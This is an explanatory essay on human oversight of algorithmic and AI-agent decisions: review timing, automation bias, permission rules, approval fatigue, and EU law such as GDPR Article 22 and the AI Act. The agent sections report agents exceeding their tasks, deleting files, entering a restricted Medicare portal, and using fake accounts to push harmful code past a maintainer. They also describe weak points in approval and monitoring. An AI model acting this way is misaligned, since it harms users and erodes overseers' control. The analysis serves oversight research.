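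In the first study, 295 people chose between these arrangements after reading that either a person or an algorithm would make the initial decision. Xia and colleagues report that aversion to algorithms made people prefer review beforehand. In the second, 974 people rated their preference on a seven-point scale. Some of them first read that a human reviewer might help them or might turn a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. The researchers report that this explanation could shift preferences towards appeals. Its effect depended on whether a person or an algorithm had decided first, but that interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

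The explanation was right about the applicant's interests. Let *a* be the chance that the algorithm approves a loan, *u* the share of refusals that a reviewer would turn into approvals, and *v* the share of approvals that the reviewer would turn into refusals. If every refused applicant appeals, then

chance of a loan with review beforehand = *a*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *a*)*u*

chance of a loan with appeals = *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*

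If the algorithm approves 60% of applicants and the reviewer would reverse 10% of approvals and 10% of refusals, an applicant's chance of a loan is 58% with review beforehand and 64% with appeals. Appeals leave every approval in place, which benefits applicants, including those who should have been refused, but not the bank.

The explanation mentioned this risk of early review but apparently not the burden of appealing. An applicant who also read that appeals can take months, and that patients appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials, might have gone back to preferring review beforehand. The two studies measured what people wanted in an imaginary case, not whether either arrangement produced more accurate or fairer decisions.

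### Professionals who could see the discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured fairness in an experiment with hiring and banking professionals, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to pay back. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well.

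The professionals had more information about the discrimination than most reviewers would have. The researchers told those using the discriminatory model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade. The model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, but the professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair model.

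However, the overseers may not have followed either model very often. The EU Policy Lab (2024), which ran the study, wrote in an early account that they "largely ignored AI advice". Having an AI also did not change how much the professionals' choices reflected the preferences they had stated at the start. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair model reduced but did not eliminate bias against women, and it did not reduce bias based on nationality. This may be because the professionals, who had rated gender as the least important characteristic, had less reason to override the model over it. Removing gender from the model before deployment therefore had some effect, whereas reviewers did not prevent discrimination when they were left to correct the discriminatory model.

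More time or evidence might not have helped these reviewers. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some lacked fitting intentions, and the payments gave them another reason to discriminate. The discriminatory models predicted performance better than the fair ones, so a professional who cared only about money would have wanted the discriminatory advice. However, Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the models on a separate group, so both kinds might predict less accurately for new applicants.

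Participants asked for better guidance on when to override. Such guidance might help people who want to be fair, but someone who intends to discriminate could ignore it. The European Commission similarly distinguishes "soft" measures that help well-meaning users from "hard" ones that restrict the others. Appeals would be a weak remedy in either case, since an applicant usually knows she was rejected but doesn't know that a man was hired.

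### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

Teachers correcting an obviously wrong grade have an easier task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one exercise each, with five answers already marked right or wrong and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair grade 8, while others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had suggested the 5. The teachers then gave their own grade.

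| Suggested grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers were slower to correct a harsh grade when they thought it came from an AI. The raw averages differed by 0.2 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and region raised the difference to 0.3 points, or 22%. The researchers found no significant difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect just as large.

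The suggested grade seems to have mattered more than its source, which fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points off. On average, teachers corrected only about half of the harsh error and even less of the lenient one, although they could have worked out the fair grade by counting ticks.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the AI's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as more competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after the grading and also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both the harsh and the lenient case. The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between these teachers and others are also uncertain.

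It is unclear whether the student in this experiment had already received the grade, so the experiment could represent review before or after a grade takes effect. The results raise a particular problem for appeals. Students contest grades that are too low, so an appeals system would mostly send teachers the harsh AI grades they are reluctant to raise, and would miss the lenient ones. A school could reduce the problem by hiding the original grade and its source from the teacher who hears the appeal.

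### Decisions without a right answer

Reviewers also have to make choices that have no single correct answer. If two options are both defensible, a person who follows the AI has not made an error, so the rates *d* and *f* have no meaning. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

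Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 specialists in causal analysis. Each worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme. They had to choose between methods at four points. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, as shown in a diagram reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know that its preference was random.

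They followed the agent's preference 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. The agent's preference for the final recommendation, set by a coin flip, had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's four random preferences about methods alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

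KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that this was a small study by a company examining its own product, and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The specialists may also have found the agent's arguments convincing, which is a legitimate reason to follow them. An auditor would have difficulty finding out from their explanations, though. When the researchers asked for justifications, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The auditor would therefore have to look at the exchange with the agent.

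### Accuracy, fairness and acceptance

An organisation may add a human reviewer to make decisions more accurate, fairer or easier for people to accept. In the Zurich experiment, acceptance rose but accuracy fell. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fairer models were less accurate. Applicants who prefer appeals because a reviewer cannot take away an approval may be choosing a system that leaves more errors uncorrected.

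The two studies also measure fairness differently. Goulas and colleagues' "grading fairness gap" is the distance between a teacher's grade and the right one, so it measures accuracy for a single student. Gaudeul and colleagues examined whether people favoured one group over another. A school that corrected only boys' grades could halve the grading gap while making unfairness between groups worse.

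Decision-makers and the people affected by their decisions can differ in what makes them accept an algorithm. Sele and Chugunova measured whether decision-makers would choose an algorithm, while Xia and colleagues asked people to imagine being subject to one. A bank that let its loan officers override an algorithm freely could satisfy the officers but make applicants more worried about the officers' prejudices. Of the three goals, acceptance is the easiest to achieve without improving any decisions. The Zurich participants rated the need to keep a human involved in important decisions at 75 out of 100 on average, even though human involvement had made their own predictions worse. They never received feedback, so they may not have known this, or they may have wanted a human involved for other reasons, such as having somebody to hold responsible.

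### Designing a direct comparison

A fair test of timing would put the same cases through both kinds of review. Researchers could use a task like the maths test, where they know the truth about everybody, and pay "applicants" according to the decisions they receive. In one group, a reviewer would check every decision before the applicant saw it. In another, applicants would receive the algorithm's decision immediately and could appeal. A third group, with no review, would show how many errors the algorithm makes by itself.

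Reviewers on appeal usually have the applicant's side and fewer cases to read. If appeals did better, those advantages might be the reason, rather than the timing of the review. Researchers would therefore need another group in which applicants submit a statement before the initial decision and reviewers have as long to read it as they would on appeal. Experiments on when a reviewer sees the AI's answer cannot replace this comparison. For example, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave people AI support before or after they judged defendants, but this varied the order of work within a single review.

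Applicants would also have to decide whether to appeal, and appealing would have to take some effort. Researchers who automatically sent every wrong refusal to a reviewer would be assuming a contest rate of 100%. Researchers should measure the contest rate separately for right and wrong decisions, and for different groups. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses 100 men and 100 women, 40 of the men and 20 of the women appeal, and reviewers reverse 80% of the refusals appealed. That leaves 68 men and 84 women wrongly refused, so the appeals would have made the system more accurate but less equal, even if every reviewer was impartial.

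Delay affects the two arrangements differently. Review beforehand makes everybody wait a little, while appeals make a few people live with a wrong decision for longer. Let *k* be the harm of making one person wait for review, and *w* the harm that a person suffers before winning an appeal, both as fractions of the harm from an error that nobody ever corrects. Then

total harm with review beforehand = errors left + number of cases × *k*

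total harm with appeals = errors left + errors reversed × *w*

In the illustrative example of 10,000 loan decisions, the good reviewer left 195 errors, while appeals left 460 and reversed 40. If *w* is 0.4, the total harm with appeals is 476. The good reviewer does less harm than appeals only if *k* is below about 0.028, meaning that the wait harms each applicant less than about 3% as much as a wrong decision would. The weak reviewer, who left 490 errors, would do more harm than appeals even if waiting were harmless.

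The experiment would need nearly 80,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 490 and 460 errors per 10,000 decisions, or somewhat fewer if researchers compared the same cases directly. They could reduce the number by including more errors than usual, but reviewers who see errors constantly may become more alert than they would be at work. A large lender or benefits agency already handles enough cases. It could assign the timing of review by odd and even case numbers, as Dane County did with its printouts, and later have experts re-examine a random sample from each group.

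## AI agents: rules set in advance, approval requests and checks of finished work

A loan refusal is a single decision, so a reviewer can check it by itself. An AI agent pursues a goal through many linked actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and it chooses most of them without asking. By the time someone checks its work, the agent may have taken twenty more steps that depend on an early mistake, and some may be impossible to undo. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that small mistakes can spread because agents work fast and across many systems at once.

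Even a reliable agent is likely to go wrong somewhere in a long task. If *e* is the chance that a single action is wrong, and mistakes are independent of each other, then over *n* actions

chance of at least one wrong action = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

An agent that gets only 0.5% of its actions wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 actions.

### Cleaning up a shared folder

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clean up a shared folder with thousands of files. The agent finds two versions of a contract with nearly identical names, keeps the newer one and permanently deletes the other, which was the signed copy. It then changes the links in other documents to point to the unsigned version and emails a client to say where the contract is.

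The manager could have prevented this with a rule written beforehand, for instance that the agent may move and rename files but never permanently delete them. This is ex ante intervention in the sense that it comes before the agent acts, though after the developer has deployed the agent. The rule would have worked even if the manager was away. But it would also have stopped the agent from deleting hundreds of real duplicates, and the manager would have had to write it without knowing what the agent would find.

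When an agent needs approval for each action, review happens before the action takes effect. If the agent requests permission to delete a file, the manager can refuse. But the request may show little more than the file's name, and the manager may already have handled 139 others that afternoon, which would make careful review difficult.

The manager could also inspect the folder when the agent has finished. A missing contract would be hard to notice in a tidy folder, so the manager would need a list of everything the agent changed. If the agent worked on the live folder, this is review after effect, and the contract is already gone. If it worked on a copy, this is review before effect, because the real files do not change until the manager accepts the new version. In both cases the inspection comes too late for the email to the client, which nobody can unsend.

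### An experiment with permission rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested in August how well rules written in advance protect people. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks, and the other seven were "overreach", such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

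Under HITL ("human in the loop"), participants allowed or denied every action. Under AUTO, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. Under POLICY, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The agent followed those rules, and five actions outside the categories ran automatically.

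| Condition | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITL | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| AUTO | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| POLICY | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The agent completed 94.1% of the required work under HITL and 96.9% under AUTO, and its completion rate was also high under POLICY. After adjustment, POLICY blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than HITL and 14.5 points less than AUTO. Only the difference from HITL remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

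Some of the POLICY participants joined later and were not randomly assigned. Among the randomly assigned participants, POLICY did even worse, at 25 points below HITL, though that group had just 16 people. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds on rules and requests under POLICY and 142 seconds on requests under HITL, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt about equally in control in all three conditions.

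### Why the rules protected people so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left them to decide later. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under POLICY, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were broad. Choosing "never" in all four would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport. The exception was private information, where both actions were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked any required actions. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it for that category. If all 35 had, and had otherwise behaved the same, POLICY would have blocked about 54% of overreach, roughly as much as AUTO. But participants could not know this when they wrote their rules.

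It is less clear why people approved so many requests under POLICY. Yan calls this analysis exploratory, and selection may explain part of the result. Anyone who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the people who did receive them were probably more willing to say yes. But counting the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of overreach still went ahead under POLICY, compared with 40% under HITL. Perhaps people felt protected by the rules they had set and read the requests less carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

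Participants sometimes approved kinds of overreach that they had said, before the simulated day began, the agent should never commit. They approved 24 of the 56 such requests they received. These approvals were not always mistakes, because Yan defined overreach by what the task required, so an action could be overreach and still be welcome. Somebody might dislike unrequested purchases in general and still want $12 travel insurance when offered it.

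Under AUTO, the model referred every overreach action to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, no overreach would have occurred, but three required actions would have failed.

Outside a simulation, a system also has to work out which rule applies to which action. Yan built a prototype that used a language model to sort software tools into categories. When a simulated user banned a category, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment avoided this problem by fixing the categories beforehand, so rules might protect people less in real use than they did in the experiment.

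Software developers, by contrast, seem to approve too much in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Rules that broad settle the decision beforehand but don't protect the developer when the agent makes a mistake.

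### Approval fatigue

People who answer one request after another may stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is part of a larger problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They argue first that the user has two jobs. The office manager wants a tidy folder, but also has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, using records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Most requests are routine, so the manager starts to answer them by habit. The manager also used to learn what was in the folder by doing the work. Now that the agent does it, the manager becomes a worse judge of the agent's work. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators.

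Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk in how developers train agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, tired users who approve everything may teach the agent to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Problems would then be even harder for users to notice. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

There is fairly strong evidence that people don't review approval requests attentively. Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it (a correct-override rate *d* of 0.136). The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission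 requests, but that figure alone proves little because most commands are harmless.

Anthropic published these figures to defend a change to its product. In the new default, called auto mode, a classifier instead of the user checks the agent's actions, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have been people who click quickly, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the decline. The comparison also does not show how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers would have blocked, so it gives *d* without the false-override rate *f*.

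Even so, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, but a person would have had to answer every request in every session.

The claim that agents weaken people's skills has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and on developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. The Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes also supports the claim, but it concerned a different kind of work. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

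### Checking the finished work

If constant approval requests don't work well, people could let the agent finish and then check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They had 36 people who knew at least basic Python use a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a "blatant" defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a "silent" defect, which passed the checks.

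Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing did not mean the code was correct. Participants readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones.

Participants were often confident in code that was wrong. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the 43 silent defects they did not fix. Their confidence was about as high when they had fixed the defect, so it was almost useless for judging whether the code worked.

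Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. But the ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because someone who gave high ratings throughout did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. An employer could therefore learn something when a reviewer says she checked a file less carefully than usual, but not much from a form on which every reviewer ticks "thorough".

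The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. Across all tasks, people made fewer and shorter eye movements when they found the defect. This pattern did not hold among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, so eye movements were not a reliable sign of careful checking. Time was a better sign, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore make reviewers who catch defects look idle.

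Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain most of the failures, but they often did the wrong kind of checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance would not be zero.

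In 35 of the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other means. So the most common failure came before participants had any contrary evidence to ignore. This is closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias than to the strong form, although in five tasks participants had the evidence and did not see what it meant.

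People were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, compared with one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. Success also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

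Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is mild evidence against the claim that using agents erodes the ability to check their work, though a sample of 36 could easily miss such an effect.

The deleted contract in the shared folder resembles a silent defect. Browsing the folder would not reveal the deletion, just as rerunning the example did not reveal the missing refunds. To notice it, the manager would have to consider which files an agent might mistake for duplicates, and then check that the signed contracts are still there.

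### A check that came after 84 days

Checking an agent's work afterwards also depends on somebody looking, and on the people affected finding out. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the company told the government agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later. The prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

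*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files, though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government caused some of the delay in responding. The Australian government could not review something it did not know about, and by September it could at most limit the consequences, because reading a file cannot be undone.

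### Fewer requests and reversible actions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a common proposal, which Microsoft made in response to a US government consultation, that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be supervising differently rather than less, although interruptions alone don't show that they step in at the right moments.

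A simple calculation shows which requests are worth making. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong action, including the work of undoing it, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. Leaving aside the harm from refusing a good action, the agent should ask when

*e* · *d* · *L* > *c*

Yan's HITL participants took about eight seconds per request and blocked about 60% of overreach. Suppose the office manager does as well, and the agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong. If reversing a wrongly renamed file takes a minute, asking about each renaming saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × 60 = 0.18 seconds, far less than the eight seconds each request takes. If recovering from a wrong permanent deletion takes ten hours, asking saves an average of 108 seconds. But if the manager is so tired that they block only 5% of wrong actions (*d* = 0.05), asking about deletions saves only nine seconds, barely more than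 the request takes. Unnecessary requests about renaming can therefore tire the manager enough to make requests about deletion barely worthwhile.

An undo function reduces *L*. If the agent moves files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and the manager can restore one in a minute, the agent has no more reason to ask before deleting a file than before renaming it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo.

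Sending fewer requests is not enough. AUTO participants received ten requests instead of 18 and blocked no more overreach than HITL participants. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. People also need a question they can answer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the difference may reflect taste, since there are many acceptable ways to write a program, but people can probably judge a plan more easily than a line of code. A request that showed the two contracts side by side, one with signatures, would give the manager a much better chance than a request that showed only a file name.

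Mitchell and colleagues propose several such changes. The agent could complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the manager sees that it deleted the signed contract and then redirected the links. Automated checks could handle anything that doesn't require judgement. Employers could plant known errors, as airport security does, and give reviewers who miss them a rest break. They could also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent finishes quickly.

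An incident in July 2026 shows the value of a separate reviewer. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused. Unlike the office manager, the maintainer was not relying on the agent to finish a job. But AISI's *Incident Report* warns that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier.

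Technical barriers limit what an agent can do no matter how tired its user is. One such barrier is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can work but cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs. The office manager could give the agent a copy of the folder and no access to email. The agent could not then destroy the signed contract or direct the client to the wrong version, but the manager would have to write to the client personally.

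Undo functions have limits too. They can't recover a payment that the recipient has spent or make a stranger forget a private message. They also work only if someone notices the mistake in time. A recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days would have erased them almost eight weeks before Australia heard about the Medicare portal.

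## What European and British law requires before and after a decision

European and British law regulate the part people play when computers are used to make decisions such as refusing a loan. The requirements depend largely on whether a person was meaningfully involved before the refusal took effect. If nobody was, the applicant can usually ask for a person to reconsider it.

### A person before the decision or a person afterwards

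The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess people's behaviour.

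An organisation may take a solely automated decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

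Article 22 therefore involves review both before and after a decision takes effect. If the bank's model refuses the woman who wants a loan for a delivery van and nobody looks at the file, the bank needs one of the three justifications, and she can normally ask for a person to reconsider. If a loan officer properly reviews the file before the refusal goes out, the decision is not solely automated, and Article 22(3) gives her no right to a second review, though she may have other ways to complain. Article 22 thus treats the two kinds of review as substitutes, but they are poor ones, because she may learn only from the refusal that the bank never saw her new contract.

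This also gives the bank a reason to add a person who contributes nothing. To prevent this, the EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require the human involvement to be meaningful. Article 22 still applies if an officer approves every score. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the level of involvement required is still unclear, and that an outsider can almost never prove whether a person really made the decision.

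An applicant needs to know how the bank reached a refusal in order to contest it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

The 2017 guidelines treat Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, which applies whether or not anyone complains. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article so that it instead lists the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company rely on a contract even if a person could have made the decision. It had not changed the law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo presented the existing text as the current rule.

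### When a credit score is the decision

Banks often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with earlier borrowers with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ after receiving SCHUFA's information. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The company disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

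OQ complained to Hesse's data protection regulator, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then went to court in Wiesbaden. The court observed that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 covered the score or only the refusal.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and it affected OQ significantly because a low score nearly always led to a refusal. The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then not have to give the applicant an explanation under these rules, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA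 had calculated the score.

Under the judgment, a score can count as the decision even if a bank employee signs off. In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, this is true even when the employee has real power to depart from the score, because the test is how far the score determines the result.

The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A bank that refuses 97% of people with low scores may be following the score, or its officers may have reached the same conclusion from payslips. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a regulator could ask the bank to withhold the score from some officers, as Dane County did with its judge.

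The ruling also leaves the applicant with a practical difficulty, because an effective review may need both a credit bureau employee and a loan officer. If the score is the decision, the duty to provide human intervention falls on the bureau, whose employee can correct the score but cannot grant the loan. The loan officer, who can grant it, may be unable to tell that the score is wrong.

### Suspended first, reviewed later

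In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty so far under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they detected possible fraud, such as needless detours, or when customers' ratings were too low. The authority also found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The timing of human intervention matters because drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed.

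Uber has appealed the decision, so the courts may still reduce or cancel the fine. The company said its policies include human reviews and chances to challenge a decision (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, according to the part of the same Reuters story carried by Euronext.

If a person reviewed every permanent deactivation before it took effect, those decisions may fall outside Article 22. Letting drivers challenge a temporary suspension afterwards does not take it outside Article 22, because the suspension was still solely automated and the challenge is one of the safeguards for such decisions. A driver suspended on Friday can lose a weekend's fares even if a reviewer restores the account on Monday.

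### What the AI Act asks of providers and users

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act impose oversight duties on the companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"), whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected. High-risk systems include many used in credit scoring, education, hiring, public services and criminal justice. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

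Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This is a pre-deployment duty meant to make review before effect possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
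- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk. These duties correspond fairly closely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Authority and a stop button provide causal power, and training and understandable output help with epistemic access. The Act does less to ensure fitting intentions, since a competent, well-trained manager can still prefer to hire men.

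For remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 adds a stronger check. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them would reject 60% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

wrong matches rejected = 1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

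right matches rejected = 1 − (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 10%

These figures are illustrative. The check catches many more wrong matches, but it also nearly doubles the number of correct matches that the police or other users lose. That trade-off is probably worthwhile when a mistake could lead to an innocent person being stopped in the street.

A second person helps less if both people look at the same blurred photograph, since they may make the same mistake. The Act does not explicitly require the second person to work without seeing the first one's answer, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference to automation bias in Skitka's experiment. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

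None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and hiring tools. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 22 is the main source of requirements for human review.

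### Automation bias as a legal term

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They welcome the Act's recognition that reviewers are fallible but find several faults in how it deals with that fallibility.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that Article 14 makes the wrong organisation, or at least too few organisations, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. It gives this duty to the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and what happens to staff who disagree. For example, a software company cannot stop a bank from giving its officers ninety seconds per file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers have to address the causes they control.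 This is plausible, since an officer with ninety seconds per file hardly has the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

They also object that awareness is a weak remedy. A provider may think it has complied by putting a warning in the manual. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about automation bias was only a partial remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, because the article requires oversight to be effective. A provider could reply that the Act requires only that people be enabled "to remain aware", and no court has settled the point.

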